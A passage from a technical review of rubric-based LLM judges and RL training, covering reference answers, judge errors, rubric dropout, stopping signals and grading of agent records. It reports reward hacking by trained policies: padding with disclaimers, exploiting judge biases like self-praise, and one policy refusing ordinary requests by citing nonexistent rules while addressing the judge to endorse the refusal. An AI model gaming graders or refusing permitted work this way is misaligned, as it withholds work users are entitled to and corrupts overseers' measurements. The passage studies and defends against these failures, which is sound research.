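The exact rates are also uncertain. Qin and colleagues took 45 of Opus 5's rubrics, with attacks written by GPT-5.5, and changed only the model that checked the answers against the certificates. The success rate was 33.3% with Opus 5 as the checker, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Either Opus 5 is too lenient or the other two are too strict. The ranking of the generators may be more reliable than the rates, but nobody repeated the ranking with another checker.

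### The effect of reference answers

The judges in these tests used rubrics written without a known good answer. Gunjal and colleagues tested judges with rubrics based on reference answers. For each of about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, they edited an answer approved by medical practitioners to make a worse version. Judges of several sizes rated each answer from 1 to 10, and a judge was right if it gave the approved answer the higher rating.

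Rubrics raised accuracy for judges of every size, and the smallest judges gained most. Rubrics based on reference answers worked best, but those written without reference answers were still better than no rubric. Small judges may be unable to identify the relevant medical facts on their own, which would explain why they gained most from a list of them.

The test favored rubrics in two ways. First, the two answers were nearly the same, so a judge without a rubric could easily give both the same rating, which counted as a mistake. Second, if the reference was the approved answer, the rubric described one of the two answers the judge compared, so any fact that the edits removed or changed could be a criterion that only the approved answer met.

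Access to a reference could also explain why studies disagree about how generated rubrics compare with human ones. In the training experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics generated from references did about as well as physicians' rubrics. RubricBench, whose generators had no references, found a gap of 22 to 28 points between generated and human rubrics.

It is probably only a small part of the explanation. Even without references, generated rubrics came within four points of physicians' rubrics in those experiments, a much smaller gap than in RubricBench. The two studies also measure different things. A policy trains on thousands of prompts, so a criterion missing from one rubric may appear in many others. In RubricBench, a missing criterion can decide the verdict because the worse response in a pair often looks better.

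The human experts in RubricBench had no reference answers either. A reference answer gives a generator some of the knowledge that the experts already had, so it should help most with factual questions like those in medicine. It would help less with a borderline safety request, unless the reference was a refusal. One could test this by giving generators reference answers for RubricBench's prompts and measuring how much of the gap disappears, but Zhang and colleagues didn't include that condition.

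## Training a model against rubric scores

Training on rubric scores has produced large gains, but a more careful judge confirms only part of them.

### The Rubrics as Rewards experiments

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The model generated 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini graded them. The comparison below used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. For the rubric rewards, the judge received the whole rubric and gave each response a single rating from 1 to 10.

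| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Every rubric reward beat the plain rating by at least 8 points. But showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric gained 7.8 points, about two thirds of the best rubric's gain. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling a fairly weak judge what a good answer contains, in whatever form.

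In Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, even the weakest rubric method scored 32.0%, while rating against a reference scored 31.7%. They write that the rubric method "significantly surpasses" the other, but the 0.3-point gap is too small to support that, because what appears to be the same recipe scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another. The result is still useful because the rubric method did as well without a reference answer, which many prompts lack.

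In the main experiments, policies trained with instance-specific rubrics also scored higher than one trained on the same four criteria for every prompt (correct, complete, concise and useful). Gunjal and colleagues explain that generic criteria miss what a particular prompt requires and the mistakes that responses to it tend to contain.

Gunjal and colleagues also repeated the training with other judges. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, the policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% with plain ratings. With the 14-billion-parameter version, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%. They say that rubrics gave stronger policies at every judge size, but of the four comparisons, the 14-billion-parameter one is effectively a tie.

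A more serious problem is that GPT-4o mini judged responses both in training and in the main HealthBench evaluation. Suppose it tends to accept "ask your doctor" as meeting the criterion "says when to call a doctor". A policy trained with rubrics could learn to write that phrase, and the same mistake would then raise its test score. The policy trained on plain ratings also learned from GPT-4o mini, but it learned to raise an overall rating, while the test grades separate criteria. The overlap could therefore favor the policies trained with rubrics.

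The science results are less vulnerable to this problem because GPQA Diamond has an answer key. On that benchmark, the policy trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher in relative terms than the one trained on plain ratings. So some of the improvement is real, but the HealthBench scores can't show how much.

### Gains that a stronger judge rejects

One way to find out is to use a gold judge, a stronger judge that grades the policy's responses but plays no part in its training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the gold judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with rubrics from RubricHub, once with GPT-4o mini as the training judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on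 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's score rose much less. On medical prompts, the panel's score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward was still rising. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the two scores stayed close throughout.

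Mahmoud and colleagues also measured what the policy was learning at each stage. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit and calculated:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all new credits)

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. The 14B and 32B policies showed the same increase as the 7B policy when GPT-4o mini judged their medical answers.

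This rate could rise even if the policy learned no new ways to exploit the judge. As real progress slows, the policy earns fewer new credits, and a larger share of them comes from the judge's ordinary inconsistency. HealthBench is a cleaner check because physicians wrote its rubrics and GPT-4.1 graded the responses. The policy trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7%, still well above its starting score. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the weaker judge's policy lost 25% of its gain, but their scores give 19%.

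The team then sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the reason for the mistake, using language models to do the sorting. The three types were about equally common:

- **Partly met (36%).** The criterion asks for several things and the response supplies only some. A warfarin note might say when to call a doctor but not why, when the criterion asks for both.
- **Unstated (35%).** The response never makes the required statement, and the judge infers it from context.
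- **Too loosely matched (29%).** The response covers the right topic or a related idea, but doesn't make the required claim.

GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both models and barely changed during training. A generator can address the first type by splitting any criterion that asks for two things, as Shen and colleagues' instructions already require.

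The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. On macro-F1, where 100 is perfect, the panel's members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o mini scored 75 to 76. By this measure, the panel is no better than the stronger training judge, so some of the credits it rejected in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may have been correct.

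### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics were at fault. They showed each of the same three models a response from the untrained policy and one from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, both with and without the rubric. With the rubric, the models preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained policy's response on 78.4%.

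The table shows how their ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed with training.

| Quality | Medical test prompts | HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward adding content. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% was on criteria that require the response to avoid something, such as false statements. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to meeting 42.5%, while its share for the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6%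 to 60.4%.

The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Longer responses contained more false claims, but mainly because they contained more claims. Responses that met more of the criteria that reward content also tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false didn't change. Still, three false statements among thirty may well be worse for a patient than one among ten.

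The test without a rubric is not fully neutral, because its instructions will tend to make the judges favor the untrained policy's short answers. The judges are told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. They also rate five qualities before giving an overall score, and two of these are conciseness and relevance.

The result on HealthBench is milder. Its physicians' rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults, and under them the trained policy improved from 21% to 31%. When the same models judged without a rubric, they rated its responses 0.24 points lower overall. No doctor compared the responses, so it isn't clear which result is closer to the truth. Both results show that the policy learned to include more, but they differ on how much the extra material harmed the responses.

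A better judge reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. On medical prompts, overall quality as rated by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. The direct remedy is to add criteria for what a response must avoid, for instance by searching for bad responses that score well, as RubricArmor does. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this remedy, so their evidence that the shortage of such criteria causes the decline is only correlational.

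### How a policy finds a judge's bias

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added one known bias at a time. One judge scores the response against the rubric, and a second checks only for a chosen habit, such as self-praise. The training reward is:

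reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the habit is present, otherwise 0)

The researchers record the rubric score separately, so they can see when the policy starts to gain bonus at the expense of that score. They trained Qwen3-4B on instructions from the VerInstruct dataset and on HealthBench prompts, with four habits for each: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The table shows when it began and how the policy did on a related test, which was IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and HealthBench for the others.

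| Dataset | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | none | – | – | 33.3% |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7% |
| VerInstruct | layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3% |
| VerInstruct | certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3% |
| HealthBench | none | – | – | 47.4% |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1% |
| HealthBench | certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4% |
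| HealthBench | phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2% |

Rewarding self-praise hurt the policy most. The policy scored 31.7% on IFBench and 42.8% on HealthBench before training, and the runs that rewarded self-praise left it worse than before training. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, however, the VerInstruct policy rewarded for self-praise scored 10.5%, compared with 8.5% for the policy trained without a bias, so a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have missed the decline.

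The odds ratio shows whether good responses contained the habit more often than bad ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 20% of good responses and 10% of bad ones contain it, the ratio is (0.2/0.8)/(0.1/0.9) = 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the habit was more common in bad responses. In both datasets, hacking started earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a habit along with good work, until the policy produces it often enough to be rewarded for it directly.

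This pattern is based on six runs, and the bonus is large, given that the team counts any rubric score above 0.5 as success. But the policy found the habits in the same order when the team changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0. If the pattern holds more widely, it is a problem for rubrics, because the easiest biases to exploit would be those that favor habits good responses share, such as clear headings and a closing disclaimer.

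### Leaving out criteria at random

If a rubric rewards the same things at every training step, a model that finds a shortcut to meeting one criterion keeps getting rewarded for it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose removing a random share of the criteria at each step. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria so that GRPO can compare them fairly. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra compute.

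Warfarin notes A and B, for example, tied at 0.73 on five criteria. If a draw removes the criteria about the word limit and naming a painkiller, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.50. If it removes those about the alternative painkiller and plain language, A scores 0.63 and B scores 1.00. These effects should roughly balance over many steps, but on some steps the reward is higher for the note that leaves out the one thing the clinic asked for. Exempting essential criteria from removal might be safer.

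The mathematical argument for dropout is about noise. Let dₖ be a response's weighted lead over its group's average on criterion k, and let f be the chance of removing each criterion. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the response's lead after dropout has:

mean = (1 − f) Σ dₖ and variance = f(1 − f) Σ dₖ²

Suppose one response leads by 1.0 on a single criterion and another leads by 0.2 on each of five. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 0.5, but the variance is 0.25 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The signal is therefore noisier when the lead depends on one criterion. This should slow the learning of tricks that satisfy only one criterion, but also of real improvements on one important criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

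Qwen3 policies were trained on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, scored the policies on two held-out tests, ResearchQA and the hard subset of HealthBench. The table gives each policy's highest gold score and its average gold score between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy and share removed | Medical: highest | Medical: late | Science: highest | Science: late |
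|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 8B, about 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| 8B, about 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, none | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 4B, about 30% | 28.0% | 23.9% | 62.6% | 47.0% |
| 4B, about 50% | 28.8% | 26.2% | 63.4% | 43.7% |

Without dropout, the 8B policy's medical gold score peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Late in training, responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science response hit the length limit. A reader would notice these problems, so differences between the two judges' scoring preferences can't explain the whole decline.

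Dropout, which removes some of the rubric's criteria at each training step, made the decline smaller in nearly every comparison but didn't stop it. The 8-billion-parameter science policy still lost 16.4 points when half the criteria were removed. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy gained from dropout, by up to 1.7 points on medicine and 3.4 on science, though removing half the criteria made no difference to its medical score.

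Judging by the table, stopping the ordinary 8B run at its peak would be a simpler remedy. It would give 67.5% on science, ten points more than the late dropout policies. The peak is partly luck because it is the best of about 30 measurements, but luck can't explain the whole ten-point gap. Finding the peak requires a gold judge such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o mini, but grading a sample every 20 steps is still far cheaper than grading every training response. Dropout is most useful when a developer can't grade these samples, or as protection against stopping a little late.

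Two variations show that the choice of criteria to remove matters. If two criteria reward the same thing, removing each with a probability of 50% removes both only a quarter of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, and it gave higher gold scores than ordinary dropout in both subjects at every model size. The POW3R method does nearly the opposite, giving more weight to the criteria on which the responses differ most. Its late medical score was 27.0%, below the 28.2% with no intervention. POW3R may put the most pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. Yang and colleagues didn't test weighting criteria by importance, so this result doesn't count against it. They also ran each setting only once, so differences of a point or so could be chance.

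### Knowing when to stop

The training judge's score is no guide to when to stop, because it keeps rising after real progress has ended. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and let it write responses. Then they measure how probable the policy finds those responses, per word or word fragment, with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

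The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. If the averages are −0.9 and −0.5, the gap is −0.4. In each of the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training.

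For policies of three sizes, stopping when the gap peaked produced a version that scored at most 0.13 percentage points below the panel's best score. The version with the highest training reward scored between 0.45 and 1.81 points below it. The method worked, but the possible gain in these runs was small. It would help more where the decline is steep, as in Yang and colleagues' science runs. It can't detect an incomplete rubric, because it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric it was given.

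In the same measurements, the untrained policy scored 0.75 on medical prompts when the rubric was in its prompt, twice the best score that training achieved without the rubric. The policy could already meet most criteria when given them, so training on these prompts mainly has to teach it which criteria to expect.

Another approach is to look for hacking in the training records. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores from different stages of training, but not the separate rubric score or the bonus. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and narrows down the step at which the change began. In five of the six runs with hacking, the better version of the agent placed the start of the change within 16 steps of the reference. In the sixth, where the change was gradual, its estimate was 82 steps late.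 Its total error was 120 steps, compared with 198 for the best general coding agent. Two simpler monitors, which assessed each step separately, missed the hacking in three runs.

All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had one bias with a clear pattern, while a real judge has several overlapping biases.

### Judges that reason before scoring

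If weak judges are easier to exploit, a developer might train a better one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that give a score immediately. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on ratings from 0 to 9 given by GPT-OSS-120B, the gold judge. They then used these smaller judges to train three policies on general prompts.

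All the judges that scored immediately led to reward hacking. Most of the policies eventually received the highest rating from the training judge, while their ratings from the gold judge rose at first and then fell. Neither larger judges nor a penalty for moving too far from the original policy prevented the decline, though larger judges delayed it.

Instance-specific rubrics didn't stop policies from learning to exploit a 14B judge. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for every prompt, and the judge used these rubrics both during its own training and while training the policies. Its agreement with the gold judge rose from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100.

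One policy trained against a reasoning judge got high ratings after it had stopped doing its tasks. Reasoning judges had seemed to solve the problem, since training with 4B and 8B versions kept raising the gold judge's ratings, steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues then read 100 of the policy's responses and found that it refused ordinary requests by citing rules that don't exist, then added text assuring the judge that the refusal was right. GPT-OSS-120B rated these responses highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this tactic.

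The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in the experiment. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy, built on Llama 3.1 8B, to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The other two policies scored lower on this test.

A gold judge is a safeguard only while the policy can't fool it too. Here the risk was high because the reasoning judges were trained to imitate the reasoning of the gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, so a response that fooled them might well fool it too. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without this imitation, the policies fooled only the training judge, and the gold judge's ratings fell as usual. Shared reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since the same trick also worked on GPT-4.1.

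As with Xie and colleagues' probes, accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to a judge's value in training. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less than the 14B judge that scored immediately did (85.9 versus 87.8), yet training against it produced completely different policies. GPT-OSS-120B is also the model that Mahmoud and colleagues found to be a reliable training judge. It agreed with their panel on 92% of criteria, but the responses in that test came from an untrained policy that had not learned to exploit a judge. RLR3's tests on deliberately bad responses showed a similar difference.

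A person can easily catch this trick by reading a few dozen responses and seeing that the policy is refusing to work. A program could also remove text addressed to the judge, if the developer knows what to look for. A criterion such as "does the requested task" could act as a gate, but the judge would still have to recognize an unjustified refusal, which GPT-OSS-120B failed to do.

### How much error training tolerates

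*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) is the most optimistic study of judge errors. It screened 52 models as judges and selected 12 to train Qwen3 policies with rubrics on medical, legal and financial prompts. The reported scores are averages over three gold judges: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

A judge's agreement with the gold judges didn't reliably predict how good the trained policy would be. Agreement here is an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge credits a criterion the response doesn't meet or misses one it does. On the hard HealthBench prompts, Gemma 4 31B had an F1 of 0.83 and Gemma 4 26B had 0.76, but the 8B policies trained with them each scored 0.34. On a mix of hard and ordinary prompts, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the gold judges more than Grok 4.20 did, but its policy scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for Grok's.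 The policy trained with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B scored 0.45.

Grading 1,000 HealthBench responses cost an estimated $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Across all the tests, the policy trained with Gemma 4 26B came within 0.010, on average, of the best policy that any judge produced. But Plesner and colleagues picked this judge after seeing the training results, so a developer should expect a larger gap. An even cheaper judge, chosen mainly for its cost and agreement, produced a policy that was 0.027 behind the best on average. On the mixed HealthBench prompts, that policy was 0.062 behind and captured only 46% of the possible improvement. The study didn't train a policy with a gold judge, so it doesn't show that a cheap judge trains a policy as well as the most expensive ones would.

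The paper's subtitle says that training is "robust to erroneous rewards", which claims more than the evidence supports. The judges' natural errors must have included systematic ones, but Plesner and colleagues didn't separate these from random errors or test which kind does harm. Earlier studies that they cite added artificial errors to verifiable rewards, whereas this one compares whole judges. Its results can't show that a policy tolerates a consistent bias. Wang and colleagues added such a bias in their experiments and found that the policy often didn't tolerate it.

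Gemma 4 26B is a capable recent model, and using it saves money mostly because its price per word is lower. Training against a much weaker judge, LFM2 24B, with an F1 of 0.54, left the smallest policy well below its untrained score. Qwen3 8B also produced policies that scored below their starting point, even though its F1 of about 0.76 matched that of Gemma 4 26B. Judges with the same measured agreement can therefore produce policies of very different quality, probably because some judges' mistakes are easier for a policy to exploit.

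The gold judges also used the same kind of rubric as the training judges. They could detect when a training judge had wrongly credited a criterion, but they would give full marks to a long, padded response that met every criterion. The study therefore provides evidence about the training judges' errors but not about what the rubrics omit.

These results agree with the others on how to choose a training judge more than the title suggests. A developer can use an inexpensive judge if it is reasonably accurate, but agreement on a fixed set of responses isn't enough to select it. A short training run with each candidate would be a better test, with several gold judges from different companies grading the trained model's responses and a person reading some of them.

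## Long and complex tasks

Grading gets harder when the output is a research report, a set of changes to a code repository, or the record of an agent's actions. An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a file editor.

Suppose the clinic that wanted a 150-word warfarin note now asks an agent for a ten-page report, with sources, on pain relief for patients who take blood thinners. The rubric needs more criteria because the report makes more claims, and the evidence for one criterion may be spread over the whole text. To check "every recommendation cites a clinical guideline", the judge has to find all the recommendations. If there are 30 and it has a 99% chance of assessing each one correctly, it has only a 74% chance of getting them all right. It may also have to open the guidelines, since the report alone doesn't show whether a citation supports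 the claim. The rubric's author also can't foresee everything the agent might do, such as relying on a withdrawn guideline or pasting patient data into a search query.

### One criterion, one long record

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures how well judges check single criteria in outputs from long and complex tasks. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each pairing an output with one criterion and a human label of met or not met. The outputs are research reports in 1,615 items, averaging about 7,100 tokens (words or word fragments), and records of coding agents in the other 843, averaging 49,400 tokens.

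Two groups of annotators labeled all the items independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers then rechecked every disagreement. The whole process took about 500 hours.

The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, so guessing scores 50%. In the coding records, 698 of the 843 criteria were met, so a judge that approved everything would be right 83% of the time but score 50%.

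| Judge | Research reports | Coding records | Coding: criteria about tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% | 90.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.8% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4% | 83.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% | 74.0% |
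| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% | 72.0% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% | – |

The best judges come close to the human annotators. But the human figure is an average of the two groups, and on coding records one group scored 94.8% and the other 86.2%, so careful people still did clearly better than GPT-5.4. (The comparison also favors the humans somewhat, because the final labels came from their own work.)

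A small judge may be good enough for reports but not for agents' records. Qwen3.5-9B was less than a point behind GPT-OSS-120B on reports but more than five points behind on coding. GPT-OSS-120B agreed closely with stronger models on medical and science answers, but it scored only 77.1% here.

RuVerBench is also easier than real grading in two ways. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous or combined several conditions. For research reports, the judge also sees only the question and the final text, so it has to check whether the report contains the required content, not whether the sources support it.

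The judges mostly made two kinds of mistakes. Sometimes they accepted partial evidence. One criterion required all information to come from 2019 to 2023, and Gemini passed a report that stated this period but used older evidence. In other cases they added a requirement. Claude Opus failed an answer that described a software filter because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of the values that agents display, compared its judge with psychologists and found a similar pattern. The judge's score exactly matched theirs on 91.8% of 1,080 criteria, and the most common disagreement was that the judge gave full credit for a criterion the psychologists considered partly met.

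A judge's mistakes depend on the model and the task. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records, where it often treated optional steps as compulsory, but lenient on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on coding records and strict on reports. On average, any two of the three leading judges shared 16.1% of their errors on reports and 20.6% on coding records. If their errors were independent, the overlap would be roughly 4% and 7%, so some criteria are hard for every judge, but most errors are specific to one model. A panel of different strong judges might therefore correct many of them, but Peng and colleagues tested only repeated votes by the same judge.

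### Prompts, batches and votes

They tested those votes, along with changes to the prompt and to the number of criteria per call, on six judges and a fifth of the benchmark. That fifth has about 170 coding criteria, of which perhaps 30 are unmet. The coding results in this part are rough because the score averages four categories, and a small category may have only three unmet criteria. One changed verdict there would move a judge's score by about four points.

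A strict prompt told the judge to pass a criterion only if the output met it explicitly and completely. On coding records, this raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and that of GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A flexible prompt, which accepted equivalent wording, lowered five of the six coding scores. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt, but the evidence for this is limited, because Kimi was the strongest of the six and had the second-largest change. Since the same prompt can raise one judge's score and lower another's, a developer has to test a prompt on the judge that will use it.

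Grading several criteria in one call had small effects on reports, ranging from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. It did much more harm on coding records, where Kimi lost 20.0 points with only two criteria per call and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 with five. GLM-5.1 had scored 80.8% on the full benchmark, so a loss of that size leaves it no better than guessing. These losses are far larger than those other researchers measured from interference between criteria on short responses. Formatting may explain some of the difference, because batched verdicts need a more complicated output format, and Peng and colleagues assigned random verdicts when they couldn't read the output.

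However, using a separate call for each criterion takes a lot of compute. Checking 20 criteria against an average coding record means reading about a million tokens, and GRPO with 16 attempts per prompt would need 16 million. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, still uses one judge call per criterion, and each call includes every action and every screenshot, of which there can be 100. Putting the long record first in the judge's prompt avoids some of this compute, because a server can then store the processed record and reuse it for the next criterion.

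Majority voting helped a little, and most of the gain came from the first few votes. Three votes by the same judge raised coding scores by 0.4 to 3.3 points, and nine votes raised five of the six scores by 0.6 to 4.0. On reports, nine votes never added as much as a point. GPT-OSS-120B's coding score first rose by 0.6 and then ended 3.6 points lower. Voting can lower a score because it makes a judge wrong more often on criteria it usually gets wrong. If a judge is right about a criterion 80% of the time, three votes are right 90% of the time and five votes 94%. If it is right only 30% of the time, three votes are right 22% of the time and five votes 16%. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and voting increased its error rate on them.

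### What happens with many criteria

In RLR3, the method that combines program checks with a judge, 95% of verdicts on single criteria were right for ordinary responses. If a rubric has K criteria and the errors are independent, the chance that all the verdicts are right is 0.95 to the power K, which falls as the rubric gets longer. But the typical random error in an unweighted average of the verdicts is √(0.05 × 0.95 / K), which also falls as K grows.

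| Criteria | All verdicts right | Typical error of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 0.13 |
| 20 | 36% | 0.05 |
| 40 | 13% | 0.03 |

When a score is averaged over K criteria, each grading error changes it by only 1/K, and false passes partly cancel false failures. With a gate, a single false failure on an essential criterion can remove the whole score. If all 20 criteria were essential, a perfect report would keep its score only 36% of the time, compared with 86% if three were essential, so a gate on a long rubric should cover very few criteria.

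A single comparison of average scores is also unreliable when the reports differ only slightly. Suppose one of two reports meets one more of 20 criteria than the other. A judge that is 95% accurate on each criterion will score the worse report higher about 14% of the time and give both the same score about 23% of the time.

Errors on one long record are unlikely to be independent, though. If the judge overlooks a failed tool call early in the record, it may wrongly pass every criterion that depends on that step. In the extreme case, all the verdicts on a report are right or wrong together, so they are all right 95% of the time, however many there are. This makes a gate more reliable but an average less reliable, because one report in 20 gets a completely wrong score and adding criteria doesn't help. With a correlation of 0.3 between errors that push the score in the same direction, the typical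 error with 20 criteria is 0.13, the same as with three criteria whose errors are independent.

### Expert rubrics tested by editing a response

One way to deal with this is to make each verdict more reliable. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026), experts at Surge AI, which sells human-written training data, write rubrics of 10 to 40 criteria per prompt. Each prompt is a single detailed request, such as drawing up a schedule under many conditions.

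To test a criterion, its writer grades a reference response by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the response so that the correct verdict flips and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. With the warfarin report, the writer might delete the warning about ibuprofen. If the judge still passes "warns against ibuprofen", either the criterion's wording is unclear or the judge is crediting expected content that isn't there. One real criterion asked for a poem without alliteration, and the judge objected to the words "his heart". After the writer defined alliteration as the repetition of stressed initial consonant sounds, the judge graded both versions correctly. The test covers only the edits the writer thinks of, but unlike checking agreement on ordinary responses, it targets false positives directly.

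The experts also avoid splitting criteria too finely. Mehta and colleagues warn that if the parts are too small, a confidently wrong answer can receive partial credit. They aim for the smallest unit that is still meaningful.

On the public benchmark of 75 prompts and 1,559 criteria, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, meeting every criterion on 40.4% of prompts. Because a response must meet an average of about 21 criteria to pass, judge errors could lower this score a lot. If the judge wrongly failed 2% of met criteria, a perfect model would pass about 66% of the prompts.

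For training, Mehta and colleagues instead used the average, meaning the share of criteria met, as the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts, with GPT-5 mini as the judge.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts, share of criteria met | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF (instruction following) | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| MultiChallenge, keeping to earlier instructions | 23.6% | 45.7% |

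The last three results count most because other groups wrote those tests and their rubrics. The training prompts were all single requests, so the gain on long conversations suggests the policy got better at keeping track of many requirements. Even so, meeting 73.4% of the criteria is far from completing the task. If each criterion were met independently, a response would meet all 19 criteria of a typical prompt about 0.3% of the time.

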